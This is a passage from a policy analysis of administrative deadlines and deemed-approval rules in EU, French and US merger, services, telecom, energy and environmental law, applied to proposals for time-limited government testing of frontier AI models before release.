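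Cook thinks the waits before the clock started grew partly because courts began to demand more of the Commission while its deadlines barely changed. In 2002 a court overturned three of its merger prohibitions, and later judgments required it to justify clearances as thoroughly as refusals. Major decisions became three or four times as long. Officials could not gather all the evidence for them in 25 working days, so they asked for more of it before the clock started. But the waits kept growing for a decade after the main judgments, including in simplified cases, so Cook does not think the courts explain the whole increase.

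Some companies seem to have preferred long talks. Facebook notified the Commission of its purchase of WhatsApp 191 days after announcing it, and the Commission cleared it in the first phase. Cook suspects that companies in several complicated mergers used the talks to avoid a second phase, though he thinks such cases were too few to raise the averages much.

In AI testing, a 30-day window that opened only when CAISI accepted a submission as complete could likewise follow months of argument over test results and software access. The window would not help the developer predict its release date, and the 30-day figure would understate the delay. Counting back from the release date, as the president's order does, avoids this problem but leaves the testers less time if the submission is poor. Early talks would be useful if the testers used them to try unfinished versions of the model, although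 they would have to repeat some tests on the final one.

As in the United States, few European mergers reach the longer stage. The Commission examined more than 300 notifications a year on average in the decade covered by the European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020). It issued 202 second-phase decisions between 1990 and 2016, fewer than eight a year. JD Supra counted ten significant EU merger investigations concluded in the first nine months of 2023, about 30% below the average for those months.

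The auditors also found that merger review left officials less time to look for cartels and other abuses that nobody had reported. Officials had to review every notified merger, and the number of mergers grew by about 40% over the decade while the competition department's staff stayed roughly the same size. A deadline on pre-release evaluations could similarly leave CAISI less time to work on models already in public use. That work would have no deadline, so managers short of staff would probably postpone it first.

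### Undoing a merger and recalling a model

The American rule depends on the government's power to act after the deadline, and with mergers that power is imperfect. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can order companies to dissolve a prohibited merger or to sell the shares and assets they acquired. The regulation also allows for cases in which nobody can fully restore the earlier situation. By the time an order comes, the merged company may have closed factories, dismissed staff and shared trade secrets internally.

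A model that runs only on the developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a merger is to undo, so in that respect the American approach suits it better. But the harm may come sooner. An illegal merger usually hurts customers gradually, through higher prices or worse products, so a late remedy still prevents later losses. If Heron could help someone make a biological weapon, a user might get that help in the first week and would still have it after the model was switched off.

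Published weights cannot be recalled, so a letter like the FTC's would have to arrive before publication. A letter sent on day 30 could discourage the developer from publishing if ignoring it carried heavy liability, but it would accomplish very little if it were sent on day 32, after the weights were out. The case for letting a developer proceed while the government keeps its power to act later is therefore much weaker for open-weight models than for mergers.

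A legislature could let the waiting period for hosted models expire on day 30, while the period for open-weight models continued until testing was finished. Slow testing could then delay open-weight models with no fixed limit, including models that proved harmless. Their developers would have a strong reason to want a second deadline that a court could extend, as in American merger law.

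## Silence as consent in EU services law and in France

Automatic clearance in EU merger review covers one specialised procedure. EU law also makes automatic approval the default for permits to provide services, and since 2014 France has made it the general rule for requests for a decision from a public authority. Both systems allow exceptions, and in France the exceptions outnumber the procedures that follow the rule.

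Lawyers call an authority's failure to answer in time "administrative silence". Judges from Europe's supreme administrative courts compared their countries' rules on it at a seminar organised with ACA-Europe, the courts' association. ACA-Europe's *Seminar in Riga on 27 April 2023* (2023) describes national laws that provide for deemed refusal, deemed approval or no decision at all when an authority stays silent. According to the seminar's questionnaire, published with France's answers in ACA-Europe's *Le juge et l'administration inerte. Le pouvoir discrétionnaire administratif* (2023), most legal systems use both deemed refusal and deemed approval.

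*Silence of the EU Authorities* (Eliantonio, 2020) explains that when an EU institution fails to answer, the EU treaty lets a person challenge that silence in court but does not treat it as a decision. The Merger Regulation is an exception to this general rule.

### Permits under the Services Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, is meant to make it easier for businesses to offer services across the EU. Under Article 13, an authority that issues permits must set a reasonable time limit for deciding on applications and publish it in advance, but the directive sets no specific number of days. The period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, and the authority must tell the applicant as quickly as possible if any are missing.

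The authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the case is complex. It must give reasons and tell the applicant before the original period ends. If it has not answered by the deadline, the law treats the permit as granted. A country may set a different rule if justified by an "overriding" reason of public interest, which the directive defines to include public safety and public health.

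Heron's testers would have finished just in time under these rules. An agency with a published limit of 30 days could have extended it by 14 if it explained before day 30 why the biology tests needed longer. The specialists finished on day 44, the last day of the extended period. If they had needed until day 50, the agency would have had to set a longer extension at the start, because it could extend the period only once.

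The directive excludes many activities, including financial services, electronic communications, transport, healthcare, gambling, broadcasting, private security, temporary work agencies, some social services, and the work of notaries and bailiffs. Several of these sectors have their own licensing laws. AI is not excluded, so the directive would probably apply if a member state required a licence to sell access to an AI model and other EU law allowed it to do so. The state would then have to justify any departure from silent approval, though public safety would be an obvious justification.

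A French case from 2017 shows how such a justification can work. A federation of beauty companies asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to suspend a decree on research involving human beings. The rules gave officials an indicative 45 days to decide on a research project, but their silence did not authorise it. According to ACA-Europe, the judge found no conflict with the Services Directive because the rules did not discriminate and were a proportionate way to protect participants. This was an urgent interim order, so it carries less weight than a full judgment, and there is almost no other French case law on Article 13(4).

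Countries differ in how they use the freedom the directive leaves them. The judges at the Riga seminar spent most of their discussion of silence on how well each system protects the applicant and whether an authority may later reject an application that its silence had already settled.

### France reverses its default

For about 150 years, silence from a French authority usually counted as a refusal. A decree of 1864 established the rule for appeals to ministers, and a law of 1900 made it general.

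Law 2013-1005 of 12 November 2013 reversed the rule, so that two months' silence now normally counts as acceptance. The president had announced the change, and the government added it by amendment while parliament was debating the bill. The new rule took effect for the state on 12 November 2014 and for local authorities and social security bodies a year later.

The government hoped that the threat of unwanted approvals would make officials answer faster. In their Senate review of the reform, Portelli and Sueur (2015), in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, thought that it was doing so, since an official who let the date pass might approve something unwise or even illegal. They gave no figures for response times before and after the reform. They did count the state procedures on each side of the line:

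| Effect of silence | State procedures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 | A parent's request that a child repeat a school year |
| Approval after a longer period | 470 | Renewing the approval of a business that handles scrap vehicles |
| Refusal, on grounds set by statute | 1,800 | Approving a gunsmith |
| Refusal, on grounds chosen by the government | 600 | Registering a boat |

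Silence therefore means approval in only 1,200 of 3,600 procedures. Silence already meant approval in 400 of these before the reform, including most building permits, so the new "general rule" changed the outcome for about 800, or 22% of the total. Local and social security bodies had far fewer procedures, about 690 by the government's provisional count in July 2015. The government issued the *Décret n° 2015-1461 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015), which lists some of the local exceptions, two days before the rule was due to apply to local authorities.

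### The exceptions

The grounds for exceptions are in the code of relations between the public and the administration, which France adopted to gather such rules in one place. As ACA-Europe sets them out, silence still means refusal in these cases:

- The applicant is asking for something other than an individual decision, such as a change to a general regulation.
- No law or regulation provides for the request, or it is a complaint or an appeal.
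- The request is financial, with some exceptions in social security.
- Silent approval would be incompatible with France's international commitments, national security, the protection of liberties and constitutional principles, or public order. The government must list these cases by decree.
- The request comes from a public employee and concerns the employer.

The government may also make exceptions by decree because of the subject of a decision or for reasons of "good administration", a phrase that Portelli called vague when he presented the review. It can set a period other than two months if a procedure is urgent or complex.

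Some of these exceptions are easy to defend, since few people would want someone to gain refugee status or entry to a highly sensitive defence site because an official had a backlog. Other exceptions have more to do with workload. According to France's answers for the seminar, the rules depart from silent approval where it would be too hard to apply, particularly where officials would struggle to meet the deadline and might approve something illegal by missing it. The answers attribute most missed deadlines to demand that has outgrown the authorities' staff and resources, especially in immigration, planning and social assistance.

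France is a poor guide to what deemed approval would do in frontier AI testing, because the government exempted many procedures in which officials were likely to run out of time or a mistaken approval would be dangerous. A rule that works for the remaining procedures could still fail when a small team of specialists has 30 days to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

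A French licence for AI models would fit the exception for national security or public order, but the government would have to list the procedure in a decree. If it failed to do so, and the law creating the licence set no default of its own, two months' silence would count as approval to release the model.

Silence can also have different effects on a first application and a renewal. If a company applies for a first approval to store or dismantle scrap vehicles, 18 months' silence counts as a refusal, but silence on an application to renew the approval counts as acceptance. Officials have already examined the company once by the time it applies for renewal, so a missed deadline is less likely to let through a company that nobody has checked.

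The mixture of rules is hard for ordinary applicants to follow. Senators Portelli and Sueur give the example of the rules a parent or student could face. Silence means approval for a change of school after two months and for enrolment outside the local catchment area after three. But it means refusal for a place in the classes that prepare students for elite colleges after two months, and for a room in university housing after eight. In 2015 the government had published a list of the silent approvals, but anyone looking for the exceptions had to search 42 decrees. The senators asked for a single list and fewer exceptions.

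Ten years later, deputies were still trying to make the rule work. Naegelen and Travert (2025), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique*, described one article of a new bill as meant to make silent acceptance effective. The article dealt largely with paperwork, which matters a great deal when no letter is sent to grant permission.

### Proving that nobody answered

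An applicant approved by silence has no signed permit to show a bank, an insurer or the police, only the date of the request and the absence of a reply. French law therefore requires the authority to send an acknowledgement. The *Codice francese*, a copy of the French code, lists what the acknowledgement must contain, including the date of receipt, the date on which silence will become a decision, and whether that decision will be an acceptance or a refusal.

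If silence will count as acceptance, the acknowledgement must also say that the applicant can ask for a certificate of the silent approval. The approval is valid without the certificate, and an applicant can request one at any time. But Portelli and Sueur found that authorities did not always send the acknowledgement without a reminder. An authority that has missed the deadline for a decision may also be slow to issue the certificate.

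The two-month period for a silent approval may also never start, because it runs only from the day the right authority receives the request. An authority that receives a request by mistake must forward it, but faces no penalty if it does not. Portelli pointed out that a small town without the staff to work out where a request belonged might never forward it, leaving the applicant to wait indefinitely.

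In April 2026, parliament adopted the bill that Naegelen and Travert had examined. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2026) would give authorities 15 days from a request to issue the certificate. Guimbretiere's *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l'exigence de dialogue démocratique* (2026), written for the CFDT trade union, reports that the Constitutional Council, which can strike down parts of a bill before it becomes law, removed 25 articles in May. The rest became Law 2026-403 on 26 May, according to the ecology ministry's website (ecologie.gouv.fr). If the article on certificates survived, it will not apply until late November 2027, because the bill delayed it by 18 months.

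An AI developer would need such a certificate at least as much as a builder does. A cloud company asked to host Heron on day 31 would want to know whether the licence existed and whether the agency had paused the review on day 12. A law could require the agency to publish the expiry date and every pause, so anyone could check the licence without asking the agency.

### Withdrawing a silent approval

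Under the French code, an authority can withdraw an approval on its own initiative or at a third party's request only if the approval was illegal, and only within four months. The rule is the same whether an official signed the approval or it arose from silence. ACA-Europe notes that an authority can also end an approval at any time if the holder no longer meets a condition the approval depends on.

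Suppose an agency under rules like these had issued Heron's licence, and the law allowed the agency to license only models that gave no serious help with biological weapons. The finding on day 44 would show that the silent licence had been illegal from the start. The agency would have about three and a half months left to withdraw it, which rules copied from the EU Merger Regulation would not have allowed.

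If the law instead required only that the developer submit a complete application, the licence would have been legal on day 30, and the agency could not withdraw it, however alarming the later finding. Even under the stricter law, the agency could not withdraw the licence if the specialists took five months longer than expected. A legislature could avoid both problems by making satisfactory results in later tests a condition of keeping the licence.

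Other people can challenge a silent approval in court on the same terms as a signed one if the decision affects them enough to give them standing, but they first have to know about it. Where a signed approval would require public notice, French law requires the authority to publish the request and the date on which silence will count as approval. The 2026 bill would set a 15-day limit for publication too.

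Public notice of a pending AI release, unlike notice of a new garage, would let competitors learn roughly when a model was coming out and time their own releases around it. But it would also give a hospital or a power company some weeks to ask what the testers had found, or to seek a court order before the developer published the weights.

### The Belgian permits

EU law limited silent approval even before the Services Directive. In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, examined environmental permits in the Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia. If the first authority did not decide in time, its silence counted as a refusal. The applicant could then go to a second authority, and if it also missed its deadline, its silence counted as a permit.

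The European Commission argued that this broke five EU directives. Four, on waste, dangerous substances in water, groundwater and industrial air pollution, required businesses to obtain authorisation before certain activities. The fifth required an assessment of projects likely to significantly affect the environment before an authority approved them.

The Flemish government had told the Commission that silent permits were rare and covered a limited field. It also said that officials examined every application thoroughly because they knew what would happen if they failed to decide. In court, Belgium did not dispute the breach and said only that its regions were preparing new rules.

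The Court ruled against Belgium on all five directives. It had already held that the groundwater directive required an express decision to permit or prohibit, made in light of the results of each investigation, and that the essential aim of the assessment directive was to have projects assessed before anyone consented to them. It concluded from these cases that authorities had to examine every application individually, and that silent authorisation was incompatible with that duty.

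The Court rejected the Flemish argument even though it did not find that any application had gone unexamined. A permit that arises from silence looks the same whether an official read the whole file and forgot to sign the permit or never opened the file, and the law would have allowed both. The rules were slow to change. WaterWorld's *Commission warns Belgium, Sweden and Finland about non-compliance with environmental laws* reported that Belgium received a further warning over silent permits after the judgment.

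### Is a duty to test an AI model a duty of this kind?

Whether the Belgian case would apply to frontier AI testing depends on what the law requires before release. Senator Warner's bills would require only that a developer give the government access in time, so releasing a model before the tests were finished would not defeat a duty like the one in that case.

OpenAI's blueprint is closer to the Belgian case, because it would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models reach the public. That requirement is much like the duty to assess a factory first, and allowing release without an evaluation once a deadline passes would defeat it. Congress could still lawfully enact both the requirement and the deadline. Belgium lost because EU directives outrank Belgian law, whereas a single American statute can create a duty and an exception to it.

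The conflict would return if a lower authority set the deadline. Suppose Congress required CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release and set no time limit. If the Commerce Department then issued a regulation that cleared a model after 30 days of silence, an opponent could argue, much as the Commission did against Belgium, that the department had removed a step Congress had made compulsory. The European ruling would not bind American judges, but they would face a similar question about what the statute required.

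The EU AI Act already provides for silent approval of a different kind of test, in which a company tries out a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, under real conditions before putting it on the market. The company must first submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both the plan and the test count as approved, according to *Article 60*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. In member states whose law does not recognise silent approval, the company must still wait for an authorisation.

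A newer article of the Act, on real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles, is stricter. According to ai-act-law.eu, it requires the company and the authority to agree on a test plan, and it applies some of Article 60's rules but not the one on silent approval.

Neither provision requires a government to examine a frontier model before release. The Act makes developers responsible for evaluating the riskiest general-purpose models, so there is no official examination that silence could replace. If the EU ever required its own officials to test such models before release, *Commission v Belgium* would be a strong argument against any member state that allowed their release by default.

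The choice also depends on the purpose of the testing. If the government mainly wants early warning, a fixed release date does limited harm. If it wants to keep dangerous models from the public, deemed approval works worst in the cases where testing matters most, because worrying results take longer to investigate. Heron's biology tests were unfinished on day 30 partly because its early answers had worried the specialists, and a model with unremarkable answers would have been cleared sooner.

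Developers can fairly reply that a duty to decide expressly, with no consequence for lateness, would again let reviews continue indefinitely. Silent refusal is a possible compromise, and the Commission's case against Belgium was about the silent approvals. In France, an applicant refused by silence can ask for the reasons and has two months to go to court. A judge who finds the refusal unlawful can annul it, order a new decision by a set date and impose a financial penalty for further delay. ACA-Europe reports that in some fields, including environmental law, the judge can also replace the authority's decision.

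## Deadlines and automatic grants in US telecom and energy regulation

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been trying since 2009 to make towns and cities decide faster on permits for wireless equipment. Two of its deadlines are 60 days long. The company gets its permit automatically if a town misses one, but gets a strong case in court if the town misses the other.

### A right to sue, then an automatic grant

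Wireless companies need local permission for most of their towers and antennas. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires local governments to decide within a reasonable time and gives a company 30 days to sue over a failure to act. Congress did not define a reasonable time, so a company could not be sure when a court would treat a delay as a failure to act.

In 2008 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC to set fixed deadlines for local governments to decide tower-siting applications. In November 2009 the FCC set limits of 90 days for equipment added to an existing tower and 150 days for other sites. It rejected CTIA's request that applications count as granted once the time ran out (Ford, 2009, *FCC adopts tower-siting shot clock*). A missed deadline gave the company only the right to sue. The ruling, quoted in SpectrumTalk's *FCC Acts on CTIA "Shot Clock" Petition*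 (2009), let the local government present its own case to the court.

The main effect was to shift the burden of explaining the delay to the town. From day 91 or day 151, a court would otherwise presume that the wait was unreasonable. Under a similar rule, Heron's developer could have sued on day 31, and the agency could have shown the judge the worrying biology answers. The specialists would probably have finished before the judge ruled.

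Cities in Texas argued that the FCC had no authority to set these deadlines. The Supreme Court left the deadlines in place in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), holding that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even on the limits of the agency's own power.

By then Congress had gone further for changes to existing wireless sites. Under the Spectrum Act of 2012, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that does not substantially alter the site's physical dimensions. The FCC's *Acceleration of Broadband Deployment by Improving Wireless Facilities Siting Policies* (2014) implemented that duty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) describes the resulting "deemed granted remedy," under which a request counts as granted if the locality fails to act within 60 days. The grant takes effect only after the company notifies the locality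 in writing.

Montgomery County, Maryland, and other localities objected that the federal government was forcing them to run a federal programme, which the Constitution forbids. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015 because the automatic grant did not require local officials to do anything.

An automatic grant is fairly easy to defend here because the town had no right to refuse a qualifying request, so its silence only delayed a permit the company was already entitled to. A government tester that has not finished its evaluation, however, does not yet know whether the model is safe to release.

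Much of the later argument has been about which requests qualify for the 60-day guarantee. A change counts as substantial, and so doesn't qualify, if it would "defeat" the features that disguise a tower. In 2020 the FCC ruled that the test was whether a reasonable person would still find the disguise effective. Under that test, a tower disguised as a pine could be raised above the trees that had hidden it if it still passed for a pine. In 2024 a court sent this definition back to the FCC because the agency had not consulted the public first. The FCC proposed it again in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

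### Shorter deadlines for small antennas

In 2018 the FCC set shorter deadlines for towns to rule on applications to attach small 5G antennas to street lights and utility poles. The clock starts when the company submits its application, so a town cannot delay it by declining to call the application complete. The town can pause the clock by promptly identifying what is missing.

The FCC also strengthened the company's position in court. A town that misses one of the new deadlines is treated as having failed to act and, unless it can show otherwise, as having unlawfully banned wireless service. The FCC expected judges to order relief in most such cases, much as they set timetables for late agencies in environmental law. It conceded that "there may be merit" in automatic grants but thought the new rules would make them unnecessary, and it might reconsider if the rules did not work.

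Wireless carriers argued in court that the FCC should have adopted automatic grants, given its own findings about delay. Local governments thought the deadlines alone went too far. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), an appeals court upheld the deadlines and the FCC's decision not to add automatic grants.

| FCC rule | Type of request | Deadline | If the local government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
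| 2009 | Equipment added to an existing tower | 90 days | Company may sue; the locality must justify the delay |
| 2009 | Other wireless sites | 150 days | Same |
| 2014 | Minor change to an existing site | 60 days | Request counts as granted |
| 2018 | Small antenna on an existing structure | 60 days | Company may sue, with a presumption that the delay is an unlawful ban |
| 2018 | Small antenna on a new structure | 90 days | Same |

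It is unclear how often localities meet these deadlines. In its 2025 notice, the FCC asked whether the deadlines were preventing unreasonable delay, whether they had reduced litigation, and how often officials reported missing information just before time ran out. These questions suggest that the FCC still lacked reliable national figures sixteen years after the first deadlines. CAISI could record its own late reviews far more easily than the FCC can track permits in thousands of towns.

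### Proposals to extend the deadlines

The 2025 notice reopened the question of automatic grants and asked what legal basis the FCC would have for them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted them for every wireless siting deadline. It also proposed automatic grants after 15 days for minor changes that the applicant certifies as directly supporting public safety or network resilience. Applicants would therefore certify their own eligibility for the shortest deadline, and a town that doubted a certification would have about two weeks to act.

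The FCC was more cautious about cables. In June 2026, it proposed giving local governments 120 days to decide on access to public rights-of-way, the land along and under streets. According to Telecompetitor, a government that missed the deadline would face a "rebuttable presumption" that it had effectively prohibited service. This is closer to the 2018 rule than to the automatic grant of 2014.

The limit would cover permits, right-of-way agreements, and access to government-owned poles and underground conduit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). The National League of Cities objects in *FCC Proposal Could Reshape How Cities Manage Wireline Deployment* (2026) that the plan goes well beyond routine streamlining and would make local requirements easier to challenge. The FCC set a November 5 deadline for public replies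 in *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026).

The FCC also asked whether the section of the 1996 Act it was relying on allows such deadlines. That question is now riskier for the agency because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the kind of deference it had applied in *City of Arlington*, so judges would now decide for themselves what the statute permits. An AI testing law that stated its own default rule would avoid this dispute.

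### A tied vote that gave Verizon everything

An automatic grant can also leave a court with nothing to review. The 1996 Act lets a telecoms company ask the FCC to stop applying a rule to it (forbearance). The FCC has a year to act, with a possible 90-day extension (D.C. Circuit, 2006). If it has not denied the petition by then, the petition counts as granted.

Verizon used this procedure to seek relief from price caps and other rules on its high-speed services, according to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*, which summarises an Associated Press report. In March 2006, with one of the FCC's five seats vacant, the commissioners split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. When the deadline passed without an order, Verizon got everything it had asked for, which was more than the draft's two supporters had wanted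 to give.

The advocacy group Public Knowledge described the grant as part of a steady deregulation of high-speed access. Several competitors, a trade association and New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel went to court. They argued that the tied vote had denied the petition, because a tie normally preserves the status quo. If it had not, they argued, the court should set aside the grant as an arbitrary FCC decision.

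The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007). The FCC acts by majority vote, so the commissioners' vote, which produced no majority, was not an action by the FCC. The court said that "Congress, not the Commission" had granted the petition, by writing the default rule into the statute.

The judges pointed out that a court reviewing an agency must examine its reasons as well as its result. Even a sensible decision goes back to the agency if the reasoning is bad. The FCC had given no reasons. The judges could not use the statement by the two commissioners who supported the draft, because they did not speak for the FCC and had not favoured a full grant.

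The challengers warned that the FCC could now favour a company and avoid court review by not deciding. The judges replied that this followed from the system Congress had chosen, and they saw no evidence of bad faith. They acknowledged that they would have no jurisdiction when the commissioners split evenly, and that these might be "the hardest cases".

### A $3 billion price without a decision

Nine years later the same court heard a case about a tied vote at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity prices. The law requires these prices to be "just and reasonable". A utility files a proposed price change with FERC, and the change takes effect after 60 days unless FERC intervenes.

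In February 2014 ISO New England, which runs the region's electricity market, held an auction for the capacity to supply power when needed three years later. There was too little competition, so administrative rules set the price. The region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion in one year.

Two of FERC's four members at the time wanted to investigate evidence that a supplier had used market power, and the other two would have approved the prices. One of those other two, who later chaired FERC, thought it had no authority to ask whether the prices were reasonable if the auction had followed approved rules. The prices took effect in September. When the advocacy group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut asked FERC to reconsider, its secretary replied that FERC had issued no order that it could reconsider.

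In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit followed *Sprint Nextel* and dismissed the case. The judges called the commissioner's view of FERC's authority "questionable at best" but had no power to rule on it. They wrote that any unfairness came from the statute and that only Congress could correct it.

The result might have been different under a more carefully drafted default rule. The judges distinguished an earlier case about agreements that allow gambling on Native American land. If the interior secretary does not act on such an agreement within 45 days, it counts as approved, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the gaming statute. Because of that limit, the court had held that the secretary must reject an unlawful agreement and that the court could review a failure to do so.

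An AI law could similarly provide that when the regulator does not decide within 30 days, a model is licensed only if it meets the safety standard. A court could then review whether the model met the standard, but the licence would be less certain, because the end of the 30 days would no longer prove that the licence was valid.

### How Congress repaired the electricity law

Under a 2018 amendment to the electricity law, if FERC lets the 60 days expire because its members are tied 2–2 or because it has too few members to act, its inaction counts as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must add a written statement to the record. An opponent can ask for a rehearing and, if FERC is still unable to act, go to court.

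In 2021 PJM, which runs the electricity market in 13 states and the District of Columbia, proposed to narrow a rule on minimum bids in its capacity auctions, and FERC's commissioners tied again. The Third Circuit applied the amendment in *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023). It reviewed the joint statement by the two commissioners who had supported the change, found it reasonable and let the change stand.

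FERC's *Brief for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in Opposition* (May 2024), filed after Ohio's utility regulator asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, explains why the judges relied on that statement. If a tied commission had no reasons, its deemed order would always be arbitrary, and any opponent could cancel a price change just by suing. Congress had meant such changes to take effect unless a majority rejected them. According to the brief, there had been only two other appeals of this kind since 2018.

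One of those appeals was partly about which date to count from when FERC had issued no order. A new market for trading electricity in the Southeast took effect after FERC's commissioners tied in October 2021, and opponents had 30 days to seek a rehearing. FERC dated its inaction to October 11 and rejected their requests, filed on November 12, as two days late. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit allowed for a Sunday and two public holidays and found the requests on time. By then the market had been operating for eight months.

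### Reviewing a release that nobody approved

The 2018 amendment covers a commission that is tied or has too few members, but not one that simply runs out of time, which is the more likely problem in AI testing.

Suppose a statute deems Heron's licence granted on day 30, with the model's biology tests half finished, and a hospital asks a court to cancel the licence. Under the reasoning in *Sprint Nextel*, the agency has made no decision for the court to review. No official has concluded that the unfinished tests were good enough, or explained why. If the agency had approved Heron on the same evidence, the hospital could at least have challenged the agency's reasoning.

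Treating the silence as an order, as Congress did for electricity, would solve only part of this problem. FERC's commissioners had formed opposing views on the proposals, so each side could give the judges an argument, but Heron's specialists have not reached a conclusion. If the law required the agency to explain the release, it could honestly say only that it had run out of time. If someone sued, a court might well find that inadequate, and the developer would then lose its protection from delay.

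Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have no veto, so a court would have no licensing decision to review even after a complete test. If the deadline passed before testing was complete, the public would lose the findings that the remaining tests would have produced.

Under either system, the law could require the testers to file a statement when time runs out, listing the tests they had completed, any results so far from unfinished tests, and the time they still needed. A judge asked to stop a release could use this evidence, although the court might have to read classified parts in private. The statement would also make deliberate inaction harder to hide, because an agency that had barely begun testing after 30 days would have to disclose that.

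## Environmental review deadlines without automatic approval

American environmental law already requires agencies to explain publicly why a review is late, and sometimes lets the applicant ask a judge for a new deadline, but a missed deadline does not result in automatic approval. Congress set such deadlines in FAST-41, a 2015 programme for large infrastructure projects, and in its 2023 amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

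NEPA, a 1969 law, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, such as permitting a mine on public land or lending money for a power line, before making them. An agency may still approve a damaging project once it has studied the damage. OpenAI's blueprint for AI testing similarly requires an evaluation without a veto. But a late NEPA study holds up the project, because the agency cannot lawfully decide until the study is done.

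Most decisions need little study. If a type of action normally has no significant effect, the agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" within days or weeks. It writes an environmental assessment if the effects look minor or are unknown, and a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that agencies used exclusions for 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews. The deadlines for assessments and statements matter only for the other 9%.

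### A public timetable for large projects

FAST-41 is Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act. Joining is voluntary, and a project usually qualifies if it needs a NEPA review, is likely to cost more than $200 million and is not eligible for a shortened procedure. The cost threshold does not apply to some tribal and carbon capture projects, according to slides by Patel (2025). Eligible sectors include mining, energy, pipelines, broadband and, more recently, artificial intelligence, so a data centre could join.

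The Permitting Council, a federal agency created to run the programme, brings together senior officials from 13 agencies and two White House offices under an executive director. FAST-41 mainly regulates the schedule of a review. It does not change what the review must cover or how it must come out, as the Council's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) points out.

A sponsor, usually the company that wants to build, first sends the Council a notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Permitting process improvement*, the executive director then has 14 days to list the project on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. The lead agency has another 60 days to write a coordinated project plan, which names every agency involved and gives a date for each review and permit. A sponsor could wait 74 days for this timetable.

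To change a date afterwards, the lead agency must consult the sponsor and give written reasons. It needs the executive director's permission to finish more than 30 days after the original final date, and it cannot change a date within the 30 days before it. Delays within government's control may lengthen the whole timetable by no more than half, unless the White House budget director allows more and explains why to Congress.

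An agency that misses a date must publish its reasons, set a new date and post a status report every month until it acts. The sponsor gets no permit in the meantime. The agency is under pressure because its delays are public and because it needs outside permission for a long extension.

That pressure has had mixed results. Agencies had 44 dates to meet between July and September 2025. They met 27, postponed 12 beyond the end of the quarter and missed two without setting new dates, according to the Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2025). The other three were for work that had been paused or cancelled.

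Agencies formally breached the rules on dates four times that quarter and three times in the quarter before, according to the Permitting Council's *FY25Q3 Performance Report* (2025). But an agency that postpones a date early enough has obeyed the law, so the length of the timetables is a better measure of punctuality than the number of breaches. At the end of September 2025, 15 of the 38 projects with timetables were due to finish later than first planned, eight of them by more than a year, and only two timetables had become shorter.

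### Did FAST-41 make reviews faster?

According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the Council's report for fiscal year 2020 claimed a large effect: the average impact statement for a FAST-41 project took about 2.5 years, 45% below the 4.5-year average for all statements between 2010 and 2018. But the programme was less than five years old, and the average covered only completed statements, so it may have left out slow projects that had joined at the start and were still unfinished.

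The advantage later shrank. ACORE, a renewable energy trade group, reported in *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* that the FAST-41 average was about four years by June 2024 and that 32% of current FAST-41 projects had exceeded 4.5 years.

These projects are hard to compare with others. *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*, a study from George Washington University, warns that covered projects differ from others in size and complexity, and that the extra coordination may also change how fast they move. The comparison could be biased in either direction, because complicated projects take longer to review, but a sponsor that volunteers for a public timetable may be unusually well prepared.

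The timetable also needs a sensible starting estimate, or a project will look late only because the estimate was wrong. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the model schedules that the Council gives agencies for each sector and recommended that the Council maintain these baseline schedules and analyse the risks to them. The Council has since done so. CAISI would face the same difficulty with a new kind of test, because it would have few earlier tests on which to base an estimate.

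### One year for an assessment, two for an impact statement

In June 2023 Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews generally, whether or not a project had joined FAST-41. The U.S. Code now gives an agency one year to complete an environmental assessment and two years to complete an impact statement. The clock starts on the earliest of three dates:

- when the agency determines that the law requires the document;
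- when it tells an applicant for a right-of-way that the application is complete;
- when it issues a notice that it intends to prepare the document.

The amendments also limit an assessment to 75 pages and an impact statement to 150, or 300 for a project of "extraordinary complexity". Citations and appendices do not count towards the limits.

An agency that cannot finish in time may set a new deadline, allowing only as much extra time as the document needs. It must consult the applicant but does not need the applicant's consent, and the law does not limit the length of the extension. If the agency misses the deadline, the project's sponsor may petition a court. A judge who agrees that the agency is late must order it to finish, normally within 90 days of the order, but can allow longer if complying with the law requires it.

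The judge sets a date and leaves the decision on the project to the agency. An agency that had properly extended its deadline would probably not be late, so the sponsor might have to argue that the extension was longer than necessary. Opponents of a project have no equivalent right to a schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of their lawsuits use the general statute on challenging federal agencies and typically attack the content of a review.

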